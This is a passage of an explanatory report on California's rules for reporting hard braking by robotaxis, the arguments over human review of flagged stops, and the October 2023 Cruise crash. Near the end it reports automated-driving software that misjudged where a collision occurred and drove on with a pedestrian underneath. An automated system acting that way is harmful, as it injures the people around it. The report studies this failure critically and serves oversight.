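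The speed-limit condition probably removes many more events, because robotaxis do much of their driving on city streets with lower limits. The department reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. This is plausible, but the force of the impact differs less than one might expect. If the taxi in the plastic-bag example had been travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) instead of 54 km/h, the car one second behind would have hit it at 34 km/h instead of 39 km/h. A vehicle also meets most pedestrians and cyclists on slow streets, so those streets are a good place to check whether it brakes for the right things.

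Three stops show how the conditions combine.

| Braking | Speed limit | Speed lost | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² for 0.4 s | 40 mph | 2.4 m/s | No; too short, and too little speed lost |
| 6 m/s² for 0.5 s | 40 mph | 3.0 m/s | Yes; it just meets the limits on duration and speed lost |
| 8 m/s² for 1 s | 25 mph | 8.0 m/s | No; the road's speed limit is too low |

The stop on the 25 mph road is by far the most violent of the three, but the company will never report it to the department. The other two differ by a tenth of a second, and only one of them will be reported. Any threshold produces borderline cases like these, so a company should not draw conclusions about safety from whether a stop met the threshold.

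How hard the vehicle brakes determines whether the minimum duration or the minimum speed loss is the stricter condition. A vehicle that brakes steadily at just over 5 m/s² needs about 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, so it has to brake for longer than the half-second minimum to be reported. Above 6 m/s², it loses 3 m/s in less than half a second but still has to brake for the full half second. For example, braking at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds reduces speed by 3.2 m/s but is not reported.

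The rule might affect how developers tune their software. They could keep a stop off the list by releasing the brakes within half a second of a false alarm. That would be a good change because, as the plastic-bag example showed, it also gives the driver behind a much better chance of avoiding a collision. Capping deceleration at 5 m/s² would keep stops off the list too, but it would be dangerous, because the taxi in the cyclist example needed 5.6 m/s² even with no delay.

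### What each report contains

The department also changed what companies must report about each event. The table compares the April 2025 proposal with the California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025), the form companies now fill in.

| April 2025 proposal | Final form |
|---|---|
| Date and time | Date and time |
| Vehicle identification number | Full 17-character vehicle identification number |
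| Latitude and longitude | Latitude and longitude, to four decimal places |
| Object that triggered the braking | Type of object that the ADS perceived to trigger the braking |
| Range and closing rate | Range in metres and closing rate in m/s |
| Magnitude and duration | Total speed lost, and the highest braking rate averaged over 0.5 s |
| No such field | Type of testing permit, with or without a driver |

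The change to the object field matters most for human review. Manufacturers had worried about having to identify the object behind each stop. The department said that the new wording addressed concerns about "labor-intensive manual review" and limited the reports to data that software could supply at scale. Someone may have to look at the pictures to be certain what triggered a stop, but not to report what the software perceived. In effect, California decided at this point that a company could report every hard stop without a person examining any of them.

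The decision is defensible, since a regulator that required a person to judge every event would get either fewer reports or hasty judgements. But it limits what a report can show. If the software mistakes steam for a wall, the company will enter something like "object on the road", as it would for a mattress that had fallen off a lorry. The company can also enter "no recognized object", and a stop reported that way deserves suspicion. Even then, the vehicle may have had a good reason to brake, such as a junction it couldn't see into.

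An analyst can still use the range and closing rate to calculate the deceleration the vehicle needed, by the same formula as in the cyclist example. If the object was 60 metres away and the gap was closing at 10 m/s, 0.8 m/s² would have been enough, and a peak braking rate of 7 m/s² would need explaining. Software could run this check on every report and select the unusual ones for a person to examine. It would miss the worst perception errors, though, because if a vehicle brakes hard for a wall it has wrongly detected 10 metres ahead, the recorded range, closing rate and braking rate are consistent with each other.

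The coordinates may be the most useful field. Four decimal places of latitude locate a stop to within about 11 metres. If shadows on a particular bridge make a company's vehicles brake, nobody could tell from a single report, but twenty reports from the same bridge would stand out on a map, especially if most of them listed no recognized object.

The form leaves out the vehicle's speed before it braked and, more seriously, whether anyone was following. It no longer has a field for the duration either, although an analyst can estimate a minimum. A vehicle that lost 12 m/s, and whose deceleration never averaged more than 8 m/s², must have braked for at least about 1.5 seconds.

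Companies must also report how many miles they test each month, which allows the department to calculate a rate of hard braking. Those rates will be hard to compare because the mileage report gives a total for each type of permit, which includes miles on 25 mph streets, where no stop is reportable. Suppose two companies each have one reportable stop per 1,000 miles on faster roads. If one tests only on those roads and the other drives 80% of its test miles on slow streets, their overall rates will be 1 and 0.2 per 1,000 miles.

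### How the department can ask for more

When a report looks odd, the department can send the company a request for information, and it can suspend, revoke or restrict the company's permit if the company doesn't respond. The department softened this power during the rulemaking. The April 2025 version gave companies ten days to answer, but the December version requires only a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. The department also cut other provisions after companies argued that only substantiated incidents, such as a breach of traffic law or an unreasonable risk of injury, should prompt a request. A single unexplained hard stop might not meet that standard, though a cluster of them on one bridge would be more likely to.

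Delay makes this worse. Companies send their braking reports monthly and in arrears. If a taxi brakes on the first of a month and the report arrives in the middle of the next, the department learns of the stop about six weeks later. By then the company may have deleted the camera footage, because no collision obliged it to keep any. For a collision, the April 2025 proposal listed the material that the department might request:

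- images and video, including camera footage that shows how the software tracked each object
- plots of the distance and speed difference between the vehicle and whatever lay in its path
- the braking and steering commands that the ADS issued

A reviewer would need the same material to judge a hard stop, but it is certain to exist only if there was a crash.

California does require companies to explain one other kind of event, in which a test driver takes over because the ADS has failed. The company must describe the underlying cause in language a non-technical person can follow, according to the California DMV. The categories include software and hardware faults, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. Someone at the company presumably has to investigate each failure to write this description. The DMV could have required the same for braking events, perhaps only for those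 with no recognized object, which would have been far less work than explaining every stop.

Police officers provide another reporting route, which doesn't depend on a threshold. An officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the department within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer marks the notice for priority review, which is meant for driving that put other people at risk. An officer behind a taxi that stops suddenly for no reason can therefore bring it to the department's attention weeks before the monthly report would, though officers will witness few false stops.

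### The end of disengagement reports

Since 2014, California had collected disengagement reports, which record when test drivers switch off the automation. In April 2025, the department planned to collect more of them. Companies would have reported monthly instead of yearly, and would have had to include disengagements that their own simulations later showed to be unnecessary.

By December the department had abandoned disengagement reports. It had complained that they mixed routine takeovers with real failures, and it also accepted the companies' argument that disengagements, system failures and immobilizations overlapped. Companies testing with a driver now report system failures, while those testing without one report immobilizations, in which the vehicle stops and a person has to intervene to move it.

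Most of this is an improvement. Ranking companies by disengagements used to make cautious ones, whose drivers took over early, look worse than reckless ones, whose drivers waited. But the change creates a gap in the reporting of false braking. Suppose a taxi on a 40 mph road brakes at 6 m/s² for a plastic bag, and the test driver overrides it after 0.4 seconds. The braking is too brief to count as an event. The takeover counts as a system failure only if a malfunction or degradation stopped the ADS from driving reliably. If the sensors and software worked as designed but misjudged the bag, the company could reasonably decide that nothing had failed and report nothing.

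The April 2025 proposal would have required a report of that takeover. Losing that report matters because a trained person who could see the road had judged on the spot that the braking was wrong. Few other records contain such a judgment, and driverless testing can't produce any. The department could have stopped requiring reports of routine disengagements and still required them when drivers override hard braking.

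### Who has to report, and since when

Under Section 227.66 of California's testing rules, a company with a testing permit must report its braking events every month, or report that it had none. A new permit holder's first report covers the period starting 60 days after the permit was issued, up from 30 days in the original proposal.

The duty to report braking events largely ends when a company moves from testing to deployment, the stage at which it can offer its vehicles to the public. The company submits the past year's braking events with its deployment application. After that, the deployment rules require reports on collisions, immobilizations, system failures and mileage. They have no equivalent section on braking, according to the section headings in the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026). The reporting form supports this reading,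 since its permit field has codes only for the two types of testing permit.

A company that wants to change its approved operating conditions must return to testing for part of the process. For an ordinary-sized car, it must drive at least another 25,000 miles under a testing permit and again report hard stops during those miles. Otherwise, a company that already sells driverless rides does not have to send the department a regular list of its hard stops.

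This seems the wrong way round. Rare faults tend to appear only after many miles, and companies drive most of those miles after deployment. If a fault causes one false stop every 100,000 miles on average, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in 50,000 miles of testing. The department might reply that a deployed system has already passed a review of its safety case. It can also still request information about particular incidents, but only those it has heard of.

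The new duties also took effect slowly, because in January 2026 the department added a 120-day delay to give companies time to set up their reporting. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the rules on 28 April and said that some provisions applied immediately while others would follow. If the 120 days are counted from that day, the delay for braking reports ended on 26 August 2026. September would then be the first full month that the reports cover, and the department would receive the data in October.

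Outsiders therefore have had almost nothing to examine, and it isn't clear how much they will get. When the department proposed the braking reports, it said it would use them to evaluate permit applications and review incidents with manufacturers. It did not mention publishing them, though it promised greater public transparency when it explained its new reports on collisions and immobilizations. Companies can also claim trade secret protection. But the department published disengagement reports for years, so there is precedent for publication. Publishing the braking reports would be worthwhile because researchers could look for clusters that the department's staff might miss.

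### Crash reports and rules elsewhere

At the federal level, companies have to report crashes but not hard braking. NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was operating at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. They must report the most serious crashes within days and many lesser ones monthly. NHTSA publishes much of the data, although companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential.

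Under the order, a vehicle counts as involved in a crash if its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision. This covers some false braking. If a taxi brakes for a shadow and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the taxi's operator may have to report the crash even though neither car touched the taxi. If both drivers stop in time, there is no crash to report.

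California now relies on this order for its own crash reports, which ends some duplication because companies testing there previously had to file two reports with similar data. If NHTSA withdraws the order, the state will keep applying the terms of the June 2025 version.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It defines an emergency manoeuvre as one that the system performs to avoid or soften an imminent collision, and it includes any demand by the system for deceleration above 5 m/s². California uses the same number, but the UN threshold applies to the deceleration the system demands and has no minimum duration. A 0.4-second demand for 6 m/s² would therefore qualify, as would an emergency stop on ice, even if the car slowed at less than 5 m/s².

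Each car under Regulation 157 must carry a data storage system that logs the start and end of every emergency manoeuvre, along with events such as the driver switching the system on or off and requests for the driver to take over. The time-stamped entries can show that the system was driving when the car braked, which is useful in a dispute about who was responsible, but the log contains no pictures and can't show whether a hazard was there. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle, but it doesn't have to send anyone a list of emergency manoeuvres, so a hard stop usually goes unreported. In California, a hard stop is reported to the regulator but may leave no lasting record in the car.

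Regulation 157 is too narrow for robotaxis because it assumes a driver who can take over. UN negotiators have therefore written a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which they scheduled for a vote in June 2026. It relies much more on manufacturers, who must present a safety case, run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service, and report serious occurrences to the authorities promptly and others periodically. These reports could include false braking that causes no crash, if the manufacturer detects it and treats it as a safety problem. Unlike under California's fixed threshold, the quality of the reports would depend on how well the manufacturer examines its own events.

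In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require information from the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. None of the reporting rules above guarantees this kind of review by a person outside the company. The everyday reporting duties depend on regulations made under the Act, and not all of the details are settled yet. The government has been aiming to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

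China has focused on what the vehicle records. A mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, sets requirements for data storage systems in vehicles with automated driving and began to apply to new models in January 2026. Like the log under Regulation 157, these systems give investigators data to use after an event, but only if someone has a reason to retrieve it.

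## Three views on when a person should examine a flagged event

California requires companies to report some of their hard stops, but it doesn't require anyone to review them. There are three main views on whether someone should. The first favors full review, in which a person examines every emergency intervention, because any of them might reveal a fault in the whole fleet. The second favors screening, in which software sorts the events and people examine only a selection. The third holds that hard stops are poor evidence, and that regulators should judge a fleet by its crashes and injuries.

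Companies and public bodies argued about much of this while California was writing its rule. The California DMV received 80 written comments on its April 2025 proposal and heard from 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco that June. Most of the comments on braking concern what companies should report to the state, not what their own engineers should study. A carmaker can object to reporting its hard stops and still examine each one in private. The comments are therefore a good guide to how useful each body thinks a hard stop is as evidence, but only an indirect guide to how much human review that body would support.

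### The case for examining every intervention

A software fault is in every car that runs the software, whereas a human driver who brakes for shadows endangers only the people behind one car. Suppose 1,000 taxis each drive 200 miles a day and share a fault that causes one false stop every 100,000 miles. The fleet will make about two false stops a day, but any one taxi will make one only about every 500 days, so a technician who inspected a single car would probably find nothing.

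Suppose also that one in 100 of these false stops leads to a collision. On average, the first collision then comes after 50 days and 100 false stops. Each stop before it is a chance to find the fault before anyone is injured, and a single software update would fix all 1,000 cars. Reviewing a human driver's near miss has no comparable benefit, because correcting that driver doesn't improve anyone else's driving.

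A person has to look at the event because the braking figures don't show whether the vehicle drove well. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which manages the city's streets and public transport, made this point in a December 2025 letter to the department. According to SFMTA's *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), braking events "can illustrate either excellent driving or unduly risky driving". SFMTA considers the driving excellent if the vehicle responds well to something it could not reasonably have foreseen, and risky if the vehicle fails to drive "prudently and defensively", so that only sudden braking prevents a crash.

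That second possibility is easy to overlook because the hazard is real and the braking is correct. The taxi that met a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van had to brake at 5.6 m/s² or more. If it had slowed from 15 to 10 m/s before passing the van, ordinary braking of 2.5 m/s² would have been enough. A reviewer who checks only whether there was a cyclist will count the emergency stop as a success. Watching the preceding ten seconds may lead them to conclude that the taxi was going too fast for a street where it couldn't see past the van. This is probably the best argument for human review, since it applies even to stops that look justified.

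SFMTA supported reports on "selected" braking events, though, and did not ask for a person to examine every stop. It accepted that unlimited reporting would produce more data than the department could analyse, but objected that the department had selected the wrong events. The rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. San Francisco has virtually none apart from its freeways, even though more automated driving has taken place there than anywhere else in California. The agency cited research showing that people outside vehicles can face a risk of death as high as 25% when a vehicle hits them at less than 35 mph. It also noted that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, tests pedestrian braking systems at 12 and 25 mph.

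The agency therefore asked the department to include any braking for a possible encounter with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The department kept the 35 mph condition without this exception. The request was reasonable, and it would have been fairly easy to meet because the form already records what type of object the software perceived. But the exception would have relied on the software's own labels. If a taxi braked for a crouching child that its software had labelled an unknown object, the stop would not appear on the list. Supporters of full review can fairly say that any filter based on what the software perceived will tend to miss the cases where it was wrong.

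Two members of the public came closer to asking for full review. The California DMV reports that they suggested a "strike system", which would record close calls and count those where someone had proved that the vehicle was unable to avoid the incident. Nobody could prove this without examining the event. They also suggested a public hearing for any company with more than three accidents. The department rejected both ideas, saying that fixed counts are too rigid and that strikes belong to a system designed for human drivers. It was right about the counts, because at the same crash rate per mile, a company with 1,000 taxis would reach its fourth accident 100 times sooner than a company with ten. But a regulator could require a review of close calls without counting strikes.

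#### Who should do the examining

Full review is worth less if the reviewer has a reason to approve the stop. SFMTA raised this problem about immobilized vehicles. Companies have to report whether a stuck vehicle interfered with an emergency scene, but the agency doubted that they were good judges of this, saying that "interference is in the eye of the beholder". In one recent incident, automated vehicles drove too close to an emergency scene, and the nearness of the responders and their equipment was then given as the reason the vehicles couldn't move.

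An engineer who helped write the braking software may be inclined to call a doubtful stop cautious when a nearby cyclist would call it late. But the engineer also understands the data far better than an outsider. A sensible compromise would be for the company to examine its own stops and for an outsider to recheck some of them.

SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) similarly suggested that the department appoint independent reviewers, and make the manufacturer pay for them, to judge each safety case against an established standard such as UL 4600, which covers the safety of autonomous products. The final rules allow the department to consult outside experts about a safety case but don't require it to. They also don't require an independent check of any company's judgement about a hard stop.

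#### Whether anyone could afford it

The obvious objection is cost. The 1,000 taxis in the example drive a total of 1.4 million miles a week. If they make one hard stop per 1,000 miles, for any reason, that is 1,400 stops a week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 350 hours, or about nine full-time reviewers. A company that runs 1,000 taxis could afford this. If each review took two hours, because the reviewer had to reconstruct what the software had predicted and which alternatives it had rejected, the company would need 70 reviewers.

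The best reply is that most stops don't need two hours. If the video shows a child running into the road, a reviewer can confirm within a minute that the hazard was real, and keep long investigations for stops that look strange. This makes full review practical, but it also weakens the best argument for it. In one minute, a reviewer will confirm that the cyclist existed but is much less likely to ask whether the taxi should have slowed down for the van.

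Privacy objections are harder to answer when the vehicle is privately owned. Nuro, which develops automated driving systems, told the California DMV that it had strong concerns about collecting identification numbers, locations and times from personally owned vehicles. The department largely agreed, and once such vehicles are on sale, their makers can leave the identification number and the exact time and place out of their reports. A reviewer judging a hard stop would need far more than those details, including video that might show the owner's home street. Full review therefore suits taxi fleets much better than private cars. Review is also less necessary in a private Level 3 car, because its user can form an opinion of the stop.

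### The case for letting software choose

Supporters of screening point out that an automated vehicle usually has a good reason to brake hard. The California DMV accepted this when it narrowed its rule, saying it wanted to avoid "over-reporting of benign safety maneuvers". Supporters object to examining every event mainly because experts would spend time confirming, for example, that a child was in the road, when they could be investigating a stop that nobody can explain.

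The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, commented on an early draft of California's rule before the state formally proposed it. Its letter, *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), warned that extra data could make it "harder to determine when there is a real safety concern" and so lead to "less safe outcomes". The alliance also doubted that the DMV had the resources to analyse everything it planned to collect. The letter doesn't mention braking, and the alliance's members would benefit from having less to report. But SFMTA, which disagreed with the industry on much else, shared the worry about the volume of braking data.

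The alliance's letter also gives some idea of what a serious investigation involves. The early draft would have given companies 24 hours to answer a preliminary notice about an incident. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that this would require analysis and coordination from "dozens of staff around the globe". The alliance had reason to exaggerate the work, but its claim is plausible because a false stop may begin with a sensor, a misclassification or a poor prediction, and different teams usually work on each of these. No company could investigate 1,400 stops a week that thoroughly.

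The taxi company has 350 hours to review 1,400 stops. Suppose that 20 of them contain serious mistakes. If reviewers examine every stop, they can spend 15 minutes on each. Suppose instead that software first discards 1,260 stops as clearly justified, wrongly including two of those with serious mistakes. Reviewers can then spend two and a half hours on each of the remaining 140. If that is long enough to recognize all 18 remaining serious mistakes, full review does better only if reviewers can find at least 19 of the 20 at 15 minutes per stop. These figures are invented, but the choice between the two methods always depends on whether the software wrongly discards more serious mistakes than hurried reviewers miss.

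#### What the screen would miss

The main danger in screening is that the software that selects events may have the same weaknesses as the driving software. If both mistake a child for a bag, the screen may discard the stop as an overreaction to litter. A company can limit this danger by also examining a random sample of the discarded events.

Even a small random sample works well for a repeated fault. If the screen discards every false stop from the fault that causes two a day, and people examine one discarded stop in 20 at random, they will see the first of these false stops after about ten days on average, compared with 50 days for the first collision. They will see one before the collision about five times in six, although the reviewer still has to recognize the fault from a single example. A random sample is much less useful for a fault that occurs once a year, since there is a 95% chance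 that nobody will examine the one stop that gave a warning.

Frequent software updates also make review harder for anyone outside the company. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, developers update their software on a rolling basis during testing, sometimes several times a day. The California DMV will collect the version number when a company adds a vehicle to its testing permit, but the braking form has no field for it. A state official who reads about a hard stop six weeks later can't tell from the report which version commanded it, or whether the company has since replaced that version. The company can look this up immediately, so it makes sense for the company to do most of the screening, but the state should at least ask for the version number so that it can check whether a fix worked.

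#### Disagreement within the industry

Developers took different positions on braking reports. The table is based on the California DMV's summaries of their comments on the April 2025 proposal.

| Commenter | View of the braking reports | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Hard braking is directly tied to safety outcomes | Reports on events such as hard braking and immobilizations, and none on disengagements |
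| Volkswagen | Harsh braking is more meaningful than disengagements | Reports on harsh braking, system failures and traffic violations |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | The expanded reporting is too broad and takes too many resources | Narrower braking triggers and time to automate the reports |
| Volvo Autonomous Solutions | The thresholds are too broad | A focus on safety-relevant events |
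| Waabi | Reports on testing outside California are a concern | Reports on testing within the state only |
| Kodiak | The volume of reporting is costly and unnecessary | Less reporting, with federal crash reports in place of disengagements |
| Daimler Truck | Opposed to monthly reports | Safety cases, federal crash reports and notices of noncompliance |
| Tesla | The reports are burdensome, repeat federal ones and may misrepresent performance | A narrower range of reportable events |

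Nuro and Volkswagen's support for braking reports deserves some weight because they might have to file the reports themselves. But they were choosing between braking and disengagements, so their comments show that they thought braking was the better measure, not necessarily a good one. Nuro also wanted companies to be able to automate their reports. It wanted the state to have the data, but not necessarily for a person to examine each stop.

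The California DMV lets developers of heavy trucks count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states towards a deployment permit, but only if they report the crashes, system failures and braking events from those miles. This is not the rule that Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, asked for. The condition seems fair, because if a company wants credit for its miles in Texas, California should be able to see how its trucks braked there.

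### The case for judging fleets by crashes and injuries

Of the companies in the table, Daimler Truck came closest to saying that the state should do without braking data. It wanted the department to rely on safety cases, crash reports and the notices that police officers issue for traffic violations. These sources cover more than crashes, since a safety case is an argument made in advance and a violation need not hurt anyone. Tesla's concern that the reports would misrepresent its vehicles supports a similar position.

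Aurora, another developer of self-driving trucks, was concerned that the public would misinterpret the data. According to the California DMV, Aurora asked for objective measures related to safety, presented in context and alongside figures for human drivers. Its examples of bad measures were disengagements and the "blocking" of emergency vehicles, but its argument applies to hard stops too. The department also said reports of appropriate braking could mislead the public about how safe the vehicles are.

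The earlier braking-threshold example shows how badly a count of hard stops can mislead. The vehicle with the high threshold brakes hard 18 times and misses two real hazards, while the one with the low threshold brakes hard 109 times and misses one. Anyone who ranked the two by hard stops would call the first vehicle six times better, although it has twice as many collisions. Ranking them by collisions gives the right order. Human review would correct part of the error, because reviewers would see that nine of the 109 stops were necessary and the other 100 were responses to harmless situations, but they still wouldn't learn about the missed hazards.

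This is a serious problem for one of San Francisco's proposals. SFCTA, the authority that plans and funds transport in the city, wanted the department to set performance standards for several kinds of event, including hard braking, and to be required to act whenever monthly reports showed that a company had exceeded one. A company close to its limit on hard stops could stay within it by making its vehicles slower to brake. It might then fail the authority's proposed standards for collisions and injuries, but only after the collisions had happened. A standard for hard braking would be safer if it counted only the stops that a reviewer had judged unnecessary, but that would put pressure on the reviewer.

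Crash data also makes it easier to compare a fleet with human drivers, because police and insurers record a great many human drivers' crashes. They have much less data on how often people brake hard, and insurers' data comes mainly from customers who agreed to its collection. SFCTA described crash rates per mile as an industry consensus, noting that both NHTSA and Waymo use them. Its list of the minimum rates the department should calculate includes collisions, injuries, deaths, immobilizations and disengagements, but not braking. So at least one supporter of braking reports also thinks crash rates should come first.

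#### Crashes need interpretation as well

Crashes can be ambiguous. If a taxi brakes for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it, the crash report will record that another driver hit the taxi. Someone has to examine the seconds before the impact to discover that the taxi had no reason to stop. Counting crashes also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. SFCTA complained that under the April 2025 proposal, applicants would report how many collisions they had but not how severe each one was. Judging a fleet by its outcomes therefore reduces the number of events that people have to examine, but it doesn't remove the need for human review.

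The more obvious objection to this approach is that it waits for people to get hurt. SFCTA argued that the Cruise crash of October 2023, in which the car dragged a pedestrian, proved that serious defects can remain after millions of miles of testing. Crash records are least informative for new companies. SFCTA calculated that 100 vehicles driving 25 miles a day would complete California's 50,000 test miles in 20 days. A record of no crashes over that period shows very little about a company's safety. SFCTA wanted a minimum of one million miles at each stage and observed that events become frequent enough to assess safety only after deployment.

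Supporters of judging by outcomes can reasonably reply that engineers can still examine every hard stop inside the company and fix whatever they find. They think using the stops to grade the company does harm, because it gives people a reason to avoid them. According to the California DMV, the alliance similarly warned that having to report disengagements could discourage test drivers from taking over when they should. An engineer may likewise learn more from a hard stop if no outsider will count it against the company.

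But under this answer, outsiders have to trust that the company does the internal work and acts on it. SFMTA complained that the rules already relied too heavily on companies' general descriptions of how their vehicles should behave, and too little on documented performance. It gave the example of automated vehicles pulling around officers who are trying to close a lane. Officers report this frequently but find it hard to document. The agency expected every application to state that the company's vehicles interact safely with first responders. If a vehicle pulls around an officer without hitting anyone, the crash figures don't include the event, and the company may claim in its safety case that this doesn't happen.

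Publishing more data would help with this. In an earlier letter, SFMTA (2025) asked the department to publish the location of every reportable event so that independent researchers and cities could look for patterns. It also proposed a working group in which local officials would discuss patterns of collisions, immobilizations and notices of noncompliance. Neither measure requires anyone to examine every event or depends on the company's opinion of its own driving. The drawback, as Aurora feared, is that people could also use the data to publish misleading rankings.

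### Four questions that divide the views

**Does hard braking predict crashes?** SFMTA called braking events "a leading indicator of crash risk", while Tesla thought that reports of them could misrepresent its vehicles. If fleets that brake hard more often go on to have more crashes per mile, a regulator can learn something from the count without examining any of the stops. If they don't, the count is of little use, but examining a single stop might still reveal a dangerous fault.

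The case for full review depends on the claim that near misses reveal faults in time to fix them. Testing that claim would require knowing how often investigations of sudden braking have led to software changes, and whether the company already knew about the faults. It would also require knowing whether each investigation began with a hard stop or only after a crash, since one that began after a crash doesn't show that reviewing near misses would have worked.

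**Can reviewers judge accurately at volume?** A person who has just approved 200 justified stops may well approve the next one without much thought. If reviewers given 15 minutes per event miss many of the serious mistakes, examining every event mainly produces a record that someone looked. Screening also depends on reviewers' accuracy, because people still judge the events that the software selects. It depends too on how many serious events the software discards.

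If independent reviewers examined every hard stop a fleet made in a year and found them all justified, that would be good evidence that the fleet rarely brakes for nothing. It would be much weaker evidence that the fleet brakes whenever it should, because the reviewers would never have seen the hazards that the vehicles failed to brake for. A regulator would have to decide how much weight to give such a finding when a company has driven few miles and had no crashes, and whether the finding should offset a poor crash record at all.

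## Requiring a human check before the vehicle continues

All three views concern review after the vehicle has driven on. A person could also look at the scene remotely while the vehicle is still stopped, and decide whether it should move.

That person would be too slow to help with the braking itself, as the motorway example showed. Once the vehicle has stopped, though, it no longer covers distance while the person decides, so the decision to move again can sometimes wait for them. A minute's wait would harm nobody in a car park, but it could kill the passengers if the vehicle had stopped on a railway crossing.

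### How a stopped vehicle gets help

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program automated vehicles to stop and ask for remote assistance when the software is unsure what to do. Waymo's remote assistants, called "fleet response" agents, answer the software's questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

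When a traffic light loses power, a Waymo vehicle treats it as a four-way stop and often crosses without help, according to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). If the software is less certain, the vehicle requests confirmation and waits. An assistant checks whether it is safe and appropriate to cross, then replies, and the vehicle drives itself through the junction.

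A remote assistant has to rely on what the vehicle transmits. Within seconds of a collision, a Cruise car sent its remote assistance centre a computer-generated recording showing the car's direction and path. Such a recording is useful, but a driver who felt a bump could also get out and look under the car.

Designers must also decide what the vehicle does while it waits for a person to respond. It can stay where it is, continue on its own or move somewhere that seems safer. Waymo's vehicles stayed where they were while they waited for confirmation at traffic lights that were out. Cruise's software could pull a car over after a collision without waiting for a person.

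### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise (2024) released two investigations of its crash in San Francisco. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The table gives Exponent's timings, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

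| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake from 19 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to move again, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | The software orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

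The first impact was probably unavoidable. The car would have had to command braking the moment the woman landed in its lane to miss her completely. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, although earlier braking might have softened the impact. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them.

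Two errors led to the second movement. The car's collision detection system used the last tracked position of nearby objects to work out where the impact had occurred. The woman was lying on the road, and the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The system wrongly concluded that she had been at the side of the car, so it chose to pull over in the outermost lane, a milder response than an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop.

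The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating out of step with the others, which the software classified as a malfunction. The software never detected that a person was underneath. At a meeting the next day, Cruise's chief executive reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

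No remote assistant could have intervened between the stop and the second movement, because the car stood still for less than a tenth of a second. A rule that the car must remain stopped after a collision would have worked regardless of how quickly anyone responded. It also wouldn't have required the software to recognize the woman or locate the impact correctly, since the car had already detected a collision.

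An assistant would then have had a fair chance of finding her. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the assistant would have had to look at that camera's picture. A Cruise vice-president who showed the full video to the mayor's office the next morning said she noticed the car move again but did not notice that it was dragging anyone.

According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one remote assistant saw the woman "flung onto hood of AV", and another saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Neither spoke to Quinn Emanuel, so it isn't clear how much they understood at the time. The dragging lasted no more than seven seconds, so they would have had little time to stop the car even if they had understood.

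### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Human reviewers established the main facts within hours. At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. He had worked this out from the remote assistance centre's data. A contractor at the scene had also photographed a blood trail showing how far the car had travelled. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone to it until 6:28 a.m., after processing the rest of the car's data.

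Later that day, the engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify this, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The reviewers found a dangerous fault quickly, but the cars that shared it kept driving for another three weeks.

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video without explaining it. In its meeting with NHTSA, the video kept freezing and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California DMV says the footage it saw ended when the vehicle first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting said they had shown the full video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. City officials saw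 the video without interruption that afternoon and immediately asked about the vehicle's second movement.

NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours of its meeting. But Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency and included it only in the third, in November. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, even after senior staff knew this was misleading.

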